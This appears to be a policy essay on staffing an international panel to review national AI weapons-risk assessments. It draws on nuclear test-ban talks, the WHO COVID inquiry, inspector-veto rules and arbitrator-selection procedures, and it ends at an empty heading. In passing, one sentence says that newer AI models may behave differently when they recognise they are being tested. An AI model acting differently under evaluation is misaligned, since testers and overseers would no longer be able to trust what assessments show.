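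The theorem does not support choosing people by region as such. Hong and Page wrote only about differences in how people tackle problems, and warned that groups with mixed identities often have more conflict and less trust. *Multiple diversity concepts and their ethical-epistemic implications* argues more generally that a case for one kind of diversity does not automatically justify another. Two chemists from different continents who both trained at Stanford may well think more alike than a chemist and a statistician from the same town.

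The simulation also differs from a review in two important ways. Its solvers are nearly equal. In one typical run, the best scored 87.3 alone and the worst 84.3, so choosing a group at random sacrificed very little ability. The candidates in the quota example range from 95 to 75. The two scales are not comparable, but the difference in experience between someone who has run dozens of tests and someone who has run none is surely not small. Everyone in the simulation also recognises a better answer at once, whereas a panel member who spots an error still has to convince the others, who may not understand it.

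Earlier research reviewed in *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* found that diversity matters more when a group estimates a quantity, and ability matters more when it solves a hard technical problem. A review panel does both. It would probably benefit from a wide range of people when estimating how much a model raises the odds of an attack, but to find the flaw in a test of software exploits, it needs someone who has run such tests.

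### A balanced board and specialist teams

A panel can reduce the conflict between regional balance and specialist knowledge by applying them at different levels. A board with members from every region would set the standards for a good assessment, and small teams of specialists would review each assessment.

The panel's mean score then matters much less. In the invented example, the panel with two seats per region still includes the three highest scores, 95, 94 and 94. If those three members do each review, the quota has not weakened the team. A team of the top four would have a mean of 93.75, against 94 without a quota. The 5.3-point drop in the panel's mean is serious only if all ten members have an equal say in the verdict, or if the case needs a skill that the quota has excluded.

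*Clustering knowledge and dispersing abilities enhances collective problem solving in a network* (Gomez and Lazer, 2019) gives some support for specialist teams. In its simulations, groups did best in the long run when people with similar knowledge worked near one another, because this preserved different bodies of knowledge across the network. Groups also did better when people of different ability were mixed. A panel could therefore put the chemists in one team and the network specialists in another, with experienced and less experienced people in each. However, these results come only from simulations, and a review that takes a few weeks may be too short for the long-run advantage to matter.

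The proposal by Morse and colleagues for the UN panel has more levels. A council of states sits above a committee of 15 to 20 experts and four working groups, each about the same size as the committee. The council would approve the experts as a slate, could add dissenting footnotes, and could change the wording of the annual report by a two-thirds majority. This might suit a general survey of AI, but in reviews of national assessments it would let a country with enough allies rewrite a finding about itself. Together, the committee and working groups would also need 75 to 100 experts, more than the field could easily supply.

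A better version for weapons risks would have a board of independent experts who could not edit a team's technical findings but could publish a comment alongside them if they disagreed. The main weakness is that the board may become symbolic, with members from some regions approving standards while members from others do all the reviews. Each team could therefore include one board member from a region with few experts, who would take part in the whole review and report back to the board.

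### A roster drawn on by case

A roster like the UN's list of investigators removes the need to fit every skill into ten seats. In the invented example, the roster could include all 20 candidates, so nobody would lose a place because of a quota. Network specialists would review a cyber assessment, and nuclear physicists would not need to take part.

The difficulty then lies in choosing the teams, because a balanced roster does not make the reviews balanced if every team comes from W and P. A rule could require each team to include someone from outside the reviewed country's region, or require each region's experts to take part in a minimum number of reviews over three years. The second option seems better because it leaves the selectors free to find the right people for an urgent case.

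Experts on a roster can also fall behind. On CyberGym, a test in which AI agents reproduce known software flaws, the best score rose from 22.6 to 83.1 per cent in about a year, according to the United Nations' preliminary report. A reviewer who last tested a model 18 months ago may not know which tests have become too easy, or how newer models behave when they recognise that they are being tested. The panel should ask people on the roster to show recent work, or to complete a short exercise with a current model each year. Members of a permanent panel can fall behind too, and three-year terms look rather long in this field.

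### Training future reviewers

Boards and rosters make better use of existing experts but do not produce new ones, as training does. Training is most valuable where it improves a region's second-best candidate. If A, L and E could each bring their second candidate up to the level of their first, the panel with two seats per region would have a mean of 89.3 instead of 86.7, which would halve the amount by which the quota lowers the mean.

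The preliminary report suggests technical secondments for regulators and new national or regional AI safety institutes. A chemist from Ghana or Peru would learn more from a year at an institute that tests models than from any course. But the British and American institutes keep much of their work secret, and might not let a visitor see the tests that a reviewer most needs to understand. Elsewhere, trainees could learn a lot by testing openly downloadable models, which doesn't require a company's permission, or by helping with a public trial like Hong and colleagues', which needs people to judge the participants' results without knowing who had used AI. Judging results for eight weeks would teach a future reviewer why so many novices fail.

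Training takes years, so a panel set up next year would have to fill its seats from the people available now. Its founders could begin with one reserved seat per region, which sacrifices little expertise and may even improve the panel if the scores are biased. They could add a second seat when a region has, say, three candidates who have taken part in a review or an equivalent exercise. The rules should state this number and provide funding for the training. Otherwise, regions would have good reason to doubt that they would ever get a second seat.

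## Whether rival states accept each other's experts

A panel with the right skills and a fair spread of regions can still fail because a government refuses to deal with one of its members. A government is most likely to refuse when the member comes from a rival country.

### Sitting, signing and examining

A government can accept a rival's expert in three ways. It may let the expert sit on a panel, which carries little risk if the panel only discusses published research. It may let its own expert sign a report that the rival's expert also signs, which makes the text harder to disown. Or it may let the rival's expert examine its secret assessment, including the test questions, which the expert will still know afterwards.

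A review panel for AI weapons risks would need all three, but most of the evidence is about experts from rival states serving together on panels. American and Chinese experts do so quite often. Both countries have had members on the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board, and the OPCW's AI group held one of its meetings in Shanghai. This work did not require either government to share secret information with the other.

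### The vote on the UN AI Panel

On 12 February 2026 the UN General Assembly voted 117 to 2, with 2 abstentions, to appoint the 40 members of the UN AI Panel. The United States and Paraguay voted against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. China and Russia voted in favour, AP reported, and so accepted a list that included two Americans.

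The two Americans were Vipin Kumar, a computer scientist at the University of Minnesota, and Martha Palmer, a retired linguist from the University of Colorado. The US delegate objected to the panel's existence, to the way the UN had chosen it, and to giving authority over AI to international bodies that "may be influenced by authoritarian regimes", but she did not object to either American or to any other member by name. Her concern about authoritarian influence was at least partly about rivals. But a list without any Chinese or Russian members would probably not have changed the American vote, because the government thought the UN should not be involved in the field. The US also declined to back the International AI Safety Report. It does not object to all UN experts, though. At the same meeting, the Assembly appointed an American to the UN's own inspection unit without a vote.

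Ukraine, by contrast, supported the panel and joined a statement by the European Union and others welcoming it. But it had "serious reservations" about the Russian member, Andrei Neznamov, because of his links to Russian institutions and his job at a state-owned bank. The Assembly voted on all 40 members as a single slate, so Ukraine could not reject him alone. Although it is at war with Russia, Ukraine abstained rather than voting against the slate.

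Only Ukraine is known to have withheld its vote because of a particular rival's expert. That is encouraging, but the panel surveys published research on non-military AI, and no government had to show it anything. The vote is therefore very weak evidence of whether China would let Kumar read its tests on nerve agents.

### The Geneva experts of 1958

Nuclear testing is a harder case because the rivals' experts had to sign a document. In the 1950s the United States would not agree to stop testing without a way to detect secret Soviet tests, while the Soviet Union wanted the ban first. President Eisenhower proposed that scientists from both sides work out how to detect explosions. The Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, had dismissed such talks as a delaying tactic, but he accepted in May 1958.

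In 1958, the American and Soviet sides each chose their own experts. Eisenhower (1958), in *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev*, quoted the Soviet government's agreement to "having both sides designate experts". Further letters discussed which countries could take part, and Eisenhower told Khrushchev he had no objection to Czechoslovak and Polish experts on the Soviet side.

The conference met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August. A single Western team, from the United States, Britain, France and Canada, faced four delegations, from the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Romania. The number of delegations meant little because, according to Scoville's *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, an account in the CIA's files, the three smaller Eastern delegations only presented papers that the Soviets had apparently written for them.

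The Americans, by contrast, sent people who disagreed about a test ban. Barth notes in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* that they included an opponent (Ernest Lawrence), a moderate supporter (Robert Bacher) and a "neutral" chairman (James Fisk). This seems worth copying, because sceptics at home will find the result harder to dismiss if their government sent one of them.

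The experts agreed on four main methods of detection: sound waves, radioactive debris, seismic waves and radio signals. They also designed a worldwide network of 160 to 170 posts on land and about ten ships, and suggested staffing each post with around 30 specialists.

The number of posts depended on how small an explosion the network had to identify. For one kiloton, about a fifteenth of the Hiroshima bomb, the Western team wanted some 650 posts and the Soviets proposed 100. The West then suggested designing the network for five kilotons, which lowered its estimate to between 160 and 170 posts. The Soviet figure for five kilotons was 130, but the Soviets accepted the Western figure shortly before the end of the talks.

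The Soviet scientists also gave way on matters that touched Soviet secrecy. The network would have 15 to 20 posts on Soviet soil. Soviet aircraft would sometimes have to collect air samples over Soviet territory with foreign observers on board, and teams would inspect sites where the instrument readings could have come from either an explosion or an earthquake. Scoville describes these as political concessions for which the Soviet scientists apparently had to wait for instructions from home. He gives a Western view of the talks, though he also records that the Western side gave way on how to detect explosions at high altitude.

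Working together changed some minds. Before the conference, many in the American delegation suspected that the Soviets wanted a network they could cheat. Afterwards, every Western representative who had discussed this suspicion with Scoville had dropped it, partly because the Soviets had kept pressing for a more sensitive network, which would have been harder to cheat.

Eisenhower thought the conclusions mattered more because the Soviet experts had agreed to them, and he offered to negotiate a treaty on that basis. An American report alone could not have had this effect, which is the best argument for getting a rival's experts to sign.

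But the experts also learned some of each other's secrets. The Soviets were so keen to use all four methods at every post on land that Scoville concluded their own stations very likely did the same. An American scientist mentioned that shielding had blocked the radio signal from a shallow underground test, and the Soviets got him to admit that the bomb had been 75 feet down. If experts revealed this much while discussing general methods, a reviewer who read an actual assessment would surely learn much more.

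### How the agreement came apart

The experts had based their conclusions about underground tests on seismic records of a single explosion, the American Rainier test of 1957. In October 1958 the United States completed a series of 37 tests, and five of the underground ones produced significant seismic waves. American seismologists concluded that small explosions were considerably harder to detect and identify than the conference had thought. Soviet diplomats refused for months to consider the new data, then sent their seismologists back to Geneva in November 1959. Yevgeny Fedorov and Fisk again led the two delegations.

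This time both sides had the same records and drew different lines through them. If *Y* is the size of an explosion in kilotons and *M* the magnitude of the tremor it causes, the American formula was

*M* = 3.65 + log *Y*

The Soviets left out the smaller explosions, recalculated some of the magnitudes and got

*M* = 4.2 + ⅔ log *Y*

The two formulas give the same magnitude at about 45 kilotons. At one kiloton, the Soviet magnitude is higher by 0.55. Small earthquakes are far more common than large ones, so a slightly weaker signal has to be distinguished from many more of them. The 1958 conference had estimated that 10,000 earthquakes a year were stronger than a one-kiloton test. The Americans now put the number at 25,000 and the Soviets, in their final report, at 3,000.

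The scientists also argued about whether the American seismograph was good enough, which stations to leave out, and whether a bomb in a huge underground cavity would produce a much weaker signal. Barth found that on each point a scientist's position "correlated fully with his nationality". Hans Bethe supported arms control and Albert Latter opposed a test ban, but both defended the American theory about cavities, which implied that a ban would be harder to police. Fedorov treated the 1958 report as binding and the new American findings as "views".

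Barth found no evidence in the official records that the Soviet scientists disbelieved their own arguments, and the Americans' terms of reference contained no instruction to disagree. Honest experts may therefore split by country when the data can be read two ways and each reading suits one government. A promise to serve in a personal capacity would not obviously have prevented this.

In 1958, Soviet experts signed a joint report that called for control posts on Soviet soil, but this did not settle who could operate them. Less than six months later, by February 1959, the Soviets had rejected international staffing for posts in the three nuclear powers, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Deadlock at Geneva*. They added that they would have no confidence in such a system even in India, Sweden and Mexico, which had no nuclear weapons.

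The 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. A comprehensive ban took until 1996. Richards and Zavales found in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* that the most important technical issues had all become apparent by 1963, so unforeseen scientific problems probably did not cause the long delay.

### The Group of Scientific Experts

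In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva created the Group of Scientific Experts, which Sweden had proposed. Governments, including both superpowers, named seismologists to the group to plan a worldwide exchange of earthquake data. The group's mandate was narrower than the 1958 one because it explicitly excluded judging whether the exchange would be good enough to verify a test ban.

The group lasted 20 years, even through the very bad East-West relations of the early 1980s. It ran three large trials, starting in 1984, 1991 and 1995, in which stations in dozens of countries sent in data. At first the countries mostly exchanged short summaries of each tremor, such as its time of arrival and strength. The Soviet Union agreed to exchange full recordings only in the second half of the 1980s. The negotiators of the 1996 treaty, which has still not entered into force, based much of its seismic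 monitoring on the group's work.

Even under that treaty, the staff of the international data centre only process the data, and each government decides for itself whether a country has tested a bomb.

The group kept rivals working together by leaving out the question most likely to divide them. That was sensible, but a review panel could not do the same, because its job would be to judge whether an assessment is good enough. The trials are a more useful precedent, because governments practised on data they were willing to share and some later shared more.

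### The search for the origins of COVID-19

The World Health Organization's study of the origins of COVID-19 concerned events in China, which had a strong interest in the findings. In May 2020 the WHO's member states asked its Director-General to look for the source of the virus. The WHO and China then agreed on terms of reference, under which Chinese scientists would do the initial studies and an international team would build on them. China had to agree to the team's final membership.

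The joint WHO-China team that studied the origins of COVID-19 had 17 Chinese and 17 international members. They worked in Wuhan from 14 January to 10 February 2021, though the visitors spent the first half of their stay in quarantine. The US government had reportedly put forward three experts, and the WHO took none of them. The only member based in the United States was Peter Daszak, whose organisation had funded research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. This gave him a conflict of interest on the most disputed question, whether the virus had leaked from that laboratory. The team had no mandate to audit a laboratory.

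The joint report of March 2021 judged a laboratory accident "extremely unlikely". When it came out, the WHO's Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said that this possibility needed further investigation and that the international members had found it difficult to get raw data. The United States and 13 other governments also issued a statement of concern. The leader of the international team, Peter Ben Embarek, later told Danish television that his Chinese counterpart had agreed to mention the laboratory theory on condition that the report did not recommend specific studies of it. The two sides had equal numbers and had to agree on the text, so either could block any sentence. This power was less useful to the international side because it was the one asking for information.

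For its next attempt, in August 2021, the WHO held an open call for applications to the Scientific Advisory Group for the Origins of Novel Pathogens (SAGO), a standing group with a wider remit. More than 700 people applied. The WHO proposed 26 of them and asked the public for comments. The list included a Chinese scientist, an American government scientist and six people who had served on the joint team.

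Members of the new group could disagree in public. The group's first report, in June 2022, called for further study of the laboratory theory and noted that the members from Brazil, China and Russia objected. But the better selection procedure did not get the group more evidence. In June 2025 it reported that the available evidence pointed to an animal origin, and that it could not rule out a laboratory accident because China had not supplied information the group had requested, including hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients. One member resigned shortly before publication, and three others asked for their names to be removed from the report.

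### Four conditions

These cases suggest that rivals might accept each other's experts when each side has the same number of seats, the technical question is narrow, the data are shared, and the report gives no verdict on a named state.

| Case | Equal seats | Narrow technical question | Shared data | No verdict on a named state | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva experts, 1958 | Two sides, no voting | Yes | Partly | Yes | Agreed report |
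| Seismic talks, 1959 | Two sides, no voting | Yes | Yes, but the sides disputed them | Yes | Split by nationality |
| Group of Scientific Experts, from 1976 | No, open to many states | Yes | Increasingly | Yes | 20 years of joint work |
| WHO and China study, 2021 | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Agreed report, soon disputed |
| SAGO, from 2021 | No | Partly | Partly | No | Open disagreement and missing data |

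Equal seats for rival states seem the least useful arrangement. The Group of Scientific Experts did well without them, and in Wuhan they helped give one side a veto. A rival may still refuse to take part without them. In that case, whether members can publish separate opinions matters more than how many members there are.

A narrow question helps rivals start work because it gives diplomats less to fight over. In 1958 the Western team refused for the first two days to discuss whether nuclear testing should stop, and the technical work began once the Soviets gave in. But the scientists still disagreed in 1959, when the question was just as technical.

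Sharing data seems almost essential. China withheld evidence from two differently chosen groups, and neither could settle the matter. But the seismologists of 1959 had the same records and still disagreed about which to count. Rivals would therefore also need to agree on how to analyse the data, preferably before anyone knows which side each method favours.

None of the reports that rival states signed without much trouble judged a particular country. A review panel can't avoid such judgements entirely, but it can keep them narrow. Governments find it easier to accept that one test used the wrong comparison group than that their assessment is unreliable, and hardest to accept that they have misled the world.

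Five cases can't prove much, and the governments' wishes may matter more than any of these conditions. The 1958 and 1959 meetings had a similar format and the same two leaders, and the 1959 meeting had better data. In 1958 the Soviets wanted an agreed report because they hoped it would lead to a test ban. In 1959 the new data threatened that ban, so they had good reason to resist the data.

### Where American and Chinese talks stand

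The US and Chinese governments first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) write in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that the talks drifted into politics and trade because the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials.

The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) describes an American delegation to the U.S.-China talks on AI made up of officials from the White House and the departments of state and commerce. The Chinese delegation included the foreign ministry and the ministries of science and of industry, though Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes the science and industry ministries as having a supporting role. Neither list mentions people who test models professionally.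 The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that the talks did not continue after the change of administration in Washington.

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to restart their dialogue on AI. The first round took place in September as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was due to lead the US side. Later that month the presidents agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents.

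CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that, according to the White House, Trump and Xi had settled on the term "super intelligence". But the Chinese government's announcement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), refers throughout to AI. The difference is small, but reviewers would need common definitions. Before the September talks, the analyst Paul Triolo expected the two sides to begin with basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*.

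Testing was on the agenda by November, and Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods for evaluating advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the presidents met in Shenzhen that month, he instead announced that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also reports that he called for an American lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. The US government had tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips that week. The presidents are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

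The US and Chinese governments are therefore willing to meet to discuss methods. They have apparently not announced a joint technical report or a plan to examine each other's assessments. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that they had not said who would staff the warning channel.

Unofficial contacts have lasted longer. The American think tank Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing have held talks on AI and national security for seven years. One American participant says in Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) that the talks rest on mutual interest, not mutual trust.

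Accepting a rival's reviewers would take more trust than holding official talks. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reported former American officials' view that the talks give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. They meant this as a reason for Americans to support the talks, but an official in Beijing could equally take it as a reason to keep American reviewers out.

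### What each country would give away

The exchange would also be lopsided. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that almost all Chinese models are open source, so American testers can download them without permission. CAISI has already published assessments of two Chinese models. Chinese testers can't do the same with the strongest American models. Anthropic's chief executive refused a Chinese think tank access to Claude Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability. In July the US government was still restricting its successor, Mythos 5, to approved American users.

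If the United States and China each reviewed the other's assessment of its own leading models, the Chinese reviewers would probably learn more about the models, since they start out knowing less. The American reviewers would mainly learn how the Chinese government tests models and which risks it has noticed. Each government could easily think the other had gained more.

Experts in China and the United States favour more modest cooperation. MacCarthy and Schonander want technical specialists to meet regularly about a short list of risks, including AI help with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, without making either side's steps depend on the other's. A Tsinghua scholar quoted in *China US launch AI dialogue*, a survey of Chinese expert opinion, calls a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and suggests technical exchanges on safety evaluation and joint or parallel exercises. In *Beijing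 and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) also argues for practical cooperation alongside competition.

### A joint exercise on open models

The two countries could start, as the seismologists did, with material that neither minds sharing. Each government's testers would download the same two models, one Chinese and one American, and ask both the same 200 hard but harmless chemistry questions. The testers would then exchange the scores and the models' full answers, and explain in writing any large differences.

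An American and a Chinese team should agree on the scoring rules before they begin. In the earlier example of the ministry and the poisoner, the same answers scored 30 per cent when refusals were counted as wrong and 55 per cent when they were excluded. If the teams chose their method after seeing the answers, each would be tempted to use the higher figure for the other country's model. The resulting dispute would be much like the 1959 argument over inconvenient seismic stations.

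Equal seats would not matter, because each country would write its own report and neither could veto the other's. The reports would discuss particular tests without judging either government. Each should also carry an expiry date, perhaps six months after publication. New data undermined the 1958 report after about four months, and AI models change faster than seismology did.

An existing initiative might help on the Chinese side. Tanner and colleagues report that in July 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which had hosted the OPCW's AI group, invited organisations worldwide to pool their methods for evaluating models. American officials may not want to join a Chinese initiative, but they could run the same tests separately.

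After a few successful rounds, the governments could exchange descriptions of how they had made their secret assessments, leaving out the questions. The STREAM checklist covers most of what a reader would need. A reviewer could find quite serious faults this way. For instance, a description of the ministry's scoring would show how it treated refusals.

The next step would be to let a rival's reviewer read the actual test questions and results, but that looks out of reach for now. Reviewers from other countries are the obvious alternative, but it is not clear whom both governments would trust. China would have reason to doubt a British reviewer, since the British and American institutes test Chinese models together. The Soviet Union refused to trust posts even in India, Sweden and Mexico, which suggests that neutrality may not be enough. Each government would at least want the right to reject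 individual reviewers, as governments have done with weapons inspectors.

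## Rules for objecting to a candidate

A right to reject reviewers can mean anything from one refusal per government to an unlimited veto. The table sets out four rules.

| Rule | What a government can do | Who holds the power |
|---|---|---|
| No right to object | Complain | Whoever appoints the members |
| Vote on the slate | Vote for or against the whole list | A majority of states |
| Limited strikes | Remove a fixed number of names without giving reasons | Each state up to its limit, the appointer beyond it |
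| Individual veto | Remove any candidate, as often as it likes | The state that is hardest to please |

The UN General Assembly used the slate rule for the UN AI Panel. A local veto keeps an expert out of one state's affairs, as when a country refuses a weapons inspector, while a general veto keeps the expert off the panel altogether.

### Why long lists are easier to block

If each candidate has a chance *v* of drawing a veto, and these chances are independent, a list of *n* names draws no veto with probability (1 − *v*)ⁿ. If *v* is 3 per cent, a list of 15 has about a 63 per cent chance of drawing no veto (0.97¹⁵), and a list of 40 has about a 30 per cent chance (0.97⁴⁰), even though each candidate on the longer list is no more objectionable.

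The chance that someone on a list will be vetoed depends as much on the number of governments as on the number of candidates. If each of 30 governments has a one-in-1,000 chance of vetoing a given candidate, that candidate has about a 3 per cent chance of being vetoed. With 190 governments, the chance rises to about 17 per cent, and a list of 15 candidates has only a 6 per cent chance of passing without a veto.

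Real vetoes are correlated, because a government's reason for rejecting one candidate, such as nationality, often applies to several. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that a quarrel leads some government to veto 12 of the 40 candidates, and no vetoes happen otherwise. Each candidate's average risk is still 3 per cent, but the list now passes intact 90 per cent of the time. The other 10 per cent of the time, it loses 12 people at once, perhaps including everyone in some field. So for a given average risk, the simple formula underestimates both how often a list passes intact and how much damage vetoes do when it doesn't.

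One government's veto may provoke another's in retaliation, which raises the average risk of a veto. Appointers will also leave off names they expect someone to veto, so a panel could have very few recorded vetoes and still consist entirely of people who offend nobody.

### The right to refuse an inspector

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets each member state refuse individual weapons inspectors. Under its *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, the OPCW's secretariat sends every member state the names, nationalities, ranks and qualifications of its proposed inspectors. A state has 30 days after acknowledging the list to refuse anyone in writing, and it need not give a reason. Anyone it does not refuse in that time is accepted. A refused inspector cannot work in that state but can still inspect other countries, and the secretariat proposes more people if it needs them.

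A state may also object to an inspector it has already accepted, but the objection takes effect only after 30 days. Once the state has received notice of an inspection, which names the team, it may not try to remove any member. The state must also accept enough inspectors for the secretariat to rotate them. If refusals hamper the work, the Director-General takes the matter to the OPCW's Executive Council, a body of member states.

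The standard terms of the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, seem looser. The agency needs a state's consent for each inspector. The state may object at any time, and the agency must then propose someone else. If repeated refusals would impede inspections, the Director General can refer the refusals to the agency's 35-nation Board of Governors "with a view to appropriate action", a phrase the clause does not define.

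### Iran's refusals

Iran has used this right heavily. In 2007 it barred 38 inspectors, apparently in retaliation for UN sanctions. Associated Press (2010) reported that Iran had since refused inspectors from the five permanent members of the Security Council, all of which have nuclear weapons. IAEA officials said that experts from these countries knew things about weapons research that the agency could not teach. Iran must have relaxed this policy later, because it had accepted French inspectors by 2023, when it removed them.

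On 16 September 2023 Iran withdrew its approval of several inspectors who, according to the IAEA (2023), had "unique knowledge in enrichment technology". It had removed another experienced inspector shortly before. According to Dawn's *IAEA condemns Iran's barring of inspectors* (2023), the agency lost about a third of its core group of most experienced inspectors for Iran. A diplomat in Vienna said that Iran had removed all the French and German members of the team, which already had no Americans or Britons.

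Al-Monitor's *IAEA blasts Iran over latest inspector exclusion* (2023) reports that Iran's foreign ministry described the move as retaliation for "political abuses" by the United States, France, Germany and Britain. The ministry did not accuse the inspectors of anything. The refusals were therefore a cluster like the one in the 40-name example, and they affected one specialism especially severely.

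The IAEA accepted that its agreement with Iran formally allowed Iran to bar the inspectors. Regular inspections of the enrichment plants continued, but the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2024) records that losing the inspectors "directly and seriously" affected the agency's ability to do this work effectively. Reuters' *Iran's barring of inspectors is serious blow to IAEA's work, Grossi says* (2023) reported that IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi called the loss a "very serious blow".

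Appeals achieved little. The board took no action at its November 2023 meeting, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Condemns Iran for Failure to Cooperate*. On 5 June 2024 it called on Iran to reverse the withdrawal, and Iran refused in a letter dated the next day. In November 2024, 14 months after the withdrawal, Iran agreed to consider accepting four other experienced inspectors. It is unclear whether Iran accepted any of them.

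Iran did give a specific reason for its next refusal. After inspecting the Fordow enrichment plant in May 2025, two inspectors took some pages describing the plant's interior back to Vienna instead of leaving them at the site. The IAEA returned the pages 12 days after the inspection and expressed regret. In August Iran objected to both inspectors, arguing that they had breached the agreement. The agency's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) calls the objection unjustified because the incident involved no breach of confidentiality. However, the rules did not require Iran to show that its reason was a good one.

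By then the argument over individual inspectors hardly mattered. Israel and the United States had bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, the IAEA had withdrawn all its inspectors for their safety, and Iran had passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. Iran and the IAEA agreed on new inspection procedures in Cairo that September, but Iran declared the agreement terminated in November, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). More attacks followed in February 2026.

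Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reported in November that the Bushehr power plant is the only site in Iran the International Atomic Energy Agency has inspected since the June 2025 attacks. Iran insists that talks on resuming inspections cannot proceed while it is under military threat. Four Western powers accused Iran of "stonewalling", according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026).

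The refusals of 2023 did not cause this breakdown, and stricter limits on objections would not have prevented it. Such limits can restrain a government that wants to stay in an arrangement, but they have little effect on one that has stopped cooperating.

Iran has also complained about an American offer of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme. A government that showed its AI tests to foreign reviewers might fear that they would get similar offers, and would want a way to exclude anyone it thought likely to accept.

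### Holds on sanctions experts

Appointments to the UN Security Council's sanctions panels are subject to a general veto. For each of several sanctions regimes, the Secretary-General picks a handful of independent experts to investigate violations, and the Council has to approve them. The committees that oversee the sanctions decide by consensus, so any of the Council's 15 members can put an appointment on hold.

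In September 2021, Russia was holding up the appointment of experts to five panels at once. The table combines details from The Business Standard's *Flouting UN sanctions in Africa?* and the Inquirer's *Russia blocking work of UN sanctions committees*.

| Panel | Position at the end of September 2021 |
|---|---|
| South Sudan | No work since 1 July |
| Democratic Republic of Congo | Mandate expired on 1 August, new panel not approved |
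| Central African Republic | Mandate expired on 31 August, new panel not approved |
| Mali | Mandate due to expire on 30 September, new panel not approved |
| Somalia | One replacement delayed, other experts able to work until mid-December |

Russia complained that the proposed panels lacked geographic balance and that some members were not impartial, diplomats told the Associated Press (*UN diplomats*, 2021). It wanted fewer Western experts and more Russians, according to Reuters (*Flouting U.N. sanctions in Africa?*, 2021). Balance is a legitimate concern, but Russia may also have objected because the panel on the Central African Republic had that year condemned "grave human rights abuses" attributed to the Wagner group, a Russian private security firm.

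These panels had only four to six members each. If each member of a five-person panel had an independent 3 per cent risk of being vetoed, the panel would get through with no vetoes 86 per cent of the time, and the chance of four given panels all failing would be about one in 2,500. These panels failed together because one government had the same complaints about all of them. Keeping a panel small therefore protects it from a veto much less than the formula implies.

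A hold on the panel for the Central African Republic ended only in December 2023. The Observer Research Foundation's *Navigating controversies* notes that this left the new members until July 2024 to deliver their final report. The holds did so much damage partly because the old members' terms ended before the Council approved their successors. If members could stay until someone replaced them, a government would gain much less by delaying approval.

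Changing the rules on candidates would not help when a single government can abolish the panel. The Arms Control Association's *Russia Ends North Korean Sanctions Panel* reports that Russia vetoed the renewal of the eight-member panel on North Korea in 2024. The founders of a review panel could avoid this by giving it a permanent mandate, or at least one that no single state could end.

### Strikes between two rivals

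A strike works like a veto, but each side has only a few. Employers and trade unions in the United States have long chosen arbitrators, the private judges who settle their disputes, by striking names. In *On the Selection of Arbitrators* (2014), De Clippel, Eliaz and Knight analysed the usual procedure, which they call veto-rank, and proposed an alternative called shortlisting.

In veto-rank, both parties receive the same list with an odd number of names. If the list has five names, each party secretly strikes two and ranks the other three. Of the candidates neither party struck, the one with the best combined ranking wins, and a lottery breaks ties.

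Suppose states X and Y must agree on one reviewer. X ranks the candidates A, B, C, D, E, and Y ranks them B, A, C, D, E. They disagree only about the order of the top two. A first place is worth two points, a second place one, and a third place none.

If both are honest, each strikes D and E. A gets two points from X and one from Y, B gets one from X and two from Y, and a lottery decides between them. But X can do better by striking B and E and ranking A, C and D in that order. X doesn't need to strike D, because Y will. Only A and C survive, and A, X's favourite, wins by three points to one instead of having an even chance in the lottery.

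Y can use the same trick by striking A and E. The table shows who is chosen in each case.

| | Y is honest | Y strikes A and E |
|---|---|---|
| X is honest | A or B, by lottery | B |
| X strikes B and E | A | C |

If both try it, they get C, although both would have preferred either A or B.

Shortlisting removes this risk. One state names three of the five candidates and the other chooses one of them. If X goes first, its best shortlist is A, D and E, and Y chooses A because it likes A best of the three. If Y goes first, it can get B in the same way. A coin toss decides who goes first, so each state has an even chance of getting its favourite, as with honest play under veto-rank. Neither state can end up with C because of a failed attempt at manipulation.

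Misreporting helps in this example because the rivals partly agree. If their preferences were exactly opposite, honest strikes under veto-rank would leave only the middle candidate, and neither side could gain by lying. Shortlisting would select the same person. But the United States and China would probably agree that some nominees were incompetent, and each could then leave the other to strike them.

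De Clippel and colleagues wanted a procedure that never picks someone when both parties would prefer another candidate, and never gives either party someone from below the middle of its list. They proved that no procedure in which both parties act at the same time can guarantee this if the parties behave strategically. Shortlisting can guarantee it, as long as each party knows the other's preferences and cares only about who is chosen.

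### The laboratory test

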